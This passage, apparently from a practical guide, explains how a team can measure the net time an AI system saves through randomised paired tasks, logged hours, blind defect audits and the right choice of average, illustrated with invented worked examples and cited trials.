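Steps 1 and 6 will probably be the last to get quicker, because most of the strongest agents' wrong results come from misreading the task or from poor judgement. Better AI systems could reduce these mistakes too. If the AI system had asked whether the council wanted the total or the additional cost of the lunches, the commissioner could have answered in a few seconds and prevented the misreading.

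## How can a team measure its own net saving?

The hours in the lunch example are invented, so a team that wants real figures has to time its own work. Just trying out an AI system isn't enough. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), 12 researchers worked on tasks in a single 100-minute session, but none worked without AI for comparison, and no independent person scored the results. The paper acknowledges that it therefore can't separate the effects of AI from those of time pressure or unclear roles.

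A team of analysts can get a better estimate of its net saving with a list of upcoming work, a coin, a timer and a colleague willing to look for errors.

### Why not just ask people?

The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points, even after many hours of using the tools. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in three studies with 2,691 participants, who did short tasks such as adding two numbers. They predicted AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds.

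Participants predicted their time working alone fairly accurately (99 seconds, compared with an actual 94). With AI, they expected to take 43 seconds but took 86. Using AI didn't correct this mistake, and people who had just used it became more convinced that it was faster. All of these tasks took less than five minutes, so the error could be larger or smaller for a financial model.

People are much better at recording how long they worked than at guessing how long they would have worked without AI. When Becker and colleagues compared programmers' own time logs with screen recordings of the same tasks, the logs showed a slowdown of 24% and the recordings 25%. Analysts should therefore log their minutes rather than estimate how many they saved.

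### Setting up the comparison

The team starts by listing work it has to do anyway, such as next quarter's forecasts. It should finish the list before anyone knows which tasks will be done with AI, because people choose different tasks when they can use AI.

METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day. If AI halves the time for code, the same work takes six hours, so the engineer is 33% faster. But the engineer may use the spare time to write eight pieces of code instead of four. That day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the engineer is 50% faster. If the extra code isn't worth much, the 50% overstates the benefit.

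Next, the team sorts the list into pairs of similar tasks for the same analyst, such as sales forecasts for two regions. A coin flip decides which task in each pair gets AI, and another decides which one the analyst does first. Without pairing, AI could by chance get most of the tasks that suit it. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised trial, found that product managers saved time on the simpler design tasks, but professional designers saved time only on the most complex one.

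Before the coin flip, the analyst writes down how long each task would take by hand. In Becker and colleagues' study, the correlation between such forecasts and the actual times was 0.59 for tasks done without AI. That is high enough for the forecasts to help correct for any remaining difference in difficulty between the groups.

The analysts then have to finish every task on the list. In METR's follow-up trial, some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people drop the hardest of these tasks, working without AI will look faster than it is. Choosing only work with a deadline helps prevent this.

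The team should also count each task in the group the coin flip assigned it to, even if an analyst ignores the AI system or secretly uses it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for the main analysis. It also recommends using one version of the AI system throughout and naming one main result in advance, which here would be total hours.

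Analysts log their time separately for specifying, waiting, drafting, checking and repairing, and reviewers add theirs. A timer that can run on only one task at a time prevents double counting when several AI agents are working at once. Waiting counts only if the analyst has nothing else to do. The log stays open for about three months after handover, so anyone who fixes a mistake can add the time it took.

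### The audit

Someone other than the auditor then shuffles the finished pieces from both groups and removes names, comments and file properties that might reveal which ones had AI help. The auditor, a colleague who did none of the work, looks for defects in each piece, spending the same time on each. The auditor may still recognise an AI system's style, so the team can ask them to guess which pieces had AI help. If they guess right much more than half the time, the audit was not blind.

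*The impact of blinding on trial results* concludes that assessors in medical trials who know which patients got a treatment probably make it look better than it is. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found this exaggeration in subjective judgements, but almost none when it combined subjective and objective outcomes. Hiding a spreadsheet's origin therefore probably matters more when judging whether a growth assumption is reasonable than when checking whether a figure matches its source.

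### Which average?

An invented example with three tasks shows how the choice of average can change the answer.

| Task | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | AI time / hand time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Monthly report | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Financial model | 20 | 12 | 0.6 |
| All three | 23 | 15.9 | 1.1 on average |

AI saves 31% of the total hours. But by the average of the three ratios of AI time to hand time, the work is 10% slower with AI, because a one-hour chart counts as much as a 20-hour model. The result also depends on which time is divided by the other. Dividing hand time by AI time gives an average of 1.06, which would make AI seem 6% faster.

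Total hours are the right measure because a manager who pays for 23 hours of work wants to know how many of them AI would save. Lijo recommends total hours for the same reason. The team also couldn't calculate the average ratio from its study, because the team does each task only one way.

The median time saving can also differ from the average. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical trial coordinators each extracted information from one trial plan with AI and from another by hand. AI cut the median time by 40% but the average time by only 28%.

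### A log of 40 tasks

Suppose a finance team runs this study on 32 forecasts and eight budget models, half of them with AI. The numbers are invented.

| Total for 20 tasks | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the draft | 126 hours | – |
| Specifying and waiting | – | 22 hours |
| Checking | 26 hours | 60 hours |
| Repair | 10 hours | 24 hours |
| Time until handover | 162 hours | 106 hours |
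| Fixes after handover | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Total time | 168 hours | 118 hours |
| Pieces with an escaped defect | 3 | 6 |

AI cut the time to a first draft by 83% and the time until handover by 35%. But twice as many AI-assisted pieces as unassisted ones had a defect, and the 35% doesn't include the time needed to fix them. Fixing the defects that the auditor found took two hours per piece and brought both groups to about the same standard. After these fixes, AI had saved 50 of 168 hours, a net saving of 30%.

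Without an auditor, people would discover the defects later, when they take longer to fix. A team can account for this with the break-even defect cost, which is the number of hours an escaped defect must take up to cancel the time AI saved. Up to handover, AI saved 2.8 hours per task, but defects escaped in 15 more pieces of work per hundred. AI is therefore worth using if an escaped defect takes up less than about 19 hours (2.8 / 0.15).

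The team estimates that a typical defect in a forecast leads to six hours of emails and corrections. By that estimate, AI saves 1.9 hours per task (2.8 − 0.15 × 6), so the team keeps using it for forecasts.

A defect in a budget model could waste 100 hours. If the time AI saves and the extra defects it lets through per budget model match the averages for the whole list, the team loses about 12 hours on each budget model it builds with AI. The team therefore decides to have a second person inspect every AI-built budget model and to measure defects again next quarter.

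### What 40 tasks can and can't show

The team can't be very sure of these results. Even METR's first trial, with 246 tasks, could reliably detect only changes of about 25% or more. Lijo calculates that detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks. At 40 tasks a quarter, this team would need more than eight years to complete that many.

If the team's times vary as much as the programmers' did, its results are compatible with anything from a 52% net saving to a 4% loss. The number of pieces with undetected defects could be anywhere from 39 per hundred higher with AI to 11 per hundred lower. If three analysts did all the work, the results mostly describe those three analysts.

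A small study can still test big claims. If a vendor promises to save 80% of the team's time, this result is strong evidence against that claim, at least on this work. About 30 tasks would usually be enough to detect the saving from an AI system that halves the total time.

The team also learns where its time goes, even from a small sample. With AI, checking took 60 of the 106 hours until handover, while specifying and waiting took 22. A faster AI system would therefore save very little, but drafts that are easier to check could save a lot. The list of defects also shows which checks aren't working.

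Like METR's trial, the study can't show which individual tasks AI helped with. Lijo shows that searching the results for tasks AI seems to do well can be misleading. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time on every task, and a team tests ten drafts for each task and calls the task reliable if at least nine are right. About 38% of tasks will pass by luck, and about 93% of their drafts will be right. If the team tested those tasks again with new drafts, only about 80% would be right.

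### What a published claim should disclose

Lijo proposes a checklist for anyone who publishes a figure for time saved. Together with the guidelines for AI trials, it suggests that readers should be able to find out:

- which tasks and people the study covered, and whether the task list was final before anyone knew which tasks would get AI
- which version of which AI system people used, and when
- how the researchers decided which tasks got AI
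- whether the times with and without AI are measurements or estimates
- which stages the time includes, especially checking and later fixes
- whether the headline figure compares total hours, medians or something else
- how many finished pieces in each group had defects, and whether the auditor knew which had AI help
- the range of uncertainty, and the number of people as well as tasks
- the break-even defect cost, if AI saves time but lets through more defects
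- what the AI system cost in money
- which result the researchers chose as the main one in advance, and who paid for the study

The finance team could report most of this in a short paragraph. It could say that AI cut total hours, including checking and later fixes, by 30% on 40 randomly assigned forecasts and budget models, with a plausible range from 52% less time to 4% more. It would also report that an auditor who didn't know which pieces were AI-assisted found defects in six of 20 that were and three of 20 that weren't. The team could use the same log to headline an 83% saving, but that figure would cover only first drafts.

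### Is the audit worth its cost?

A manager could reasonably object that the audit takes more time than the information is worth. If each piece takes four hours to audit, all 40 take 160 hours, more than three times as many as AI saved during the study.

The manager is right about some work. If a defect takes only ten minutes to fix, AI would save more than two and a half hours per task even if every AI-assisted piece had a defect. No audit result could then change the decision to use AI, so the team shouldn't do one.

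When defects cost more, the team can audit a sample. For example, auditing all eight budget models and a random quarter of the 32 forecasts takes 64 hours instead of 160. Each audited forecast then counts four times in the estimate of the overall defect rate. The team should draw the sample after handover, so that nobody takes extra care over the pieces to be audited.

The 64 hours are still more than the study saved, but the saving continues after the study ends. At 2.5 hours per task and 160 tasks a year, the team saves 400 hours a year. The sample includes only about four forecasts from each group, far too few to compare defect rates. The team could continue to audit two or three randomly chosen forecasts a month, and to do a few by hand for comparison, until it has enough to tell whether more defects get through with AI.
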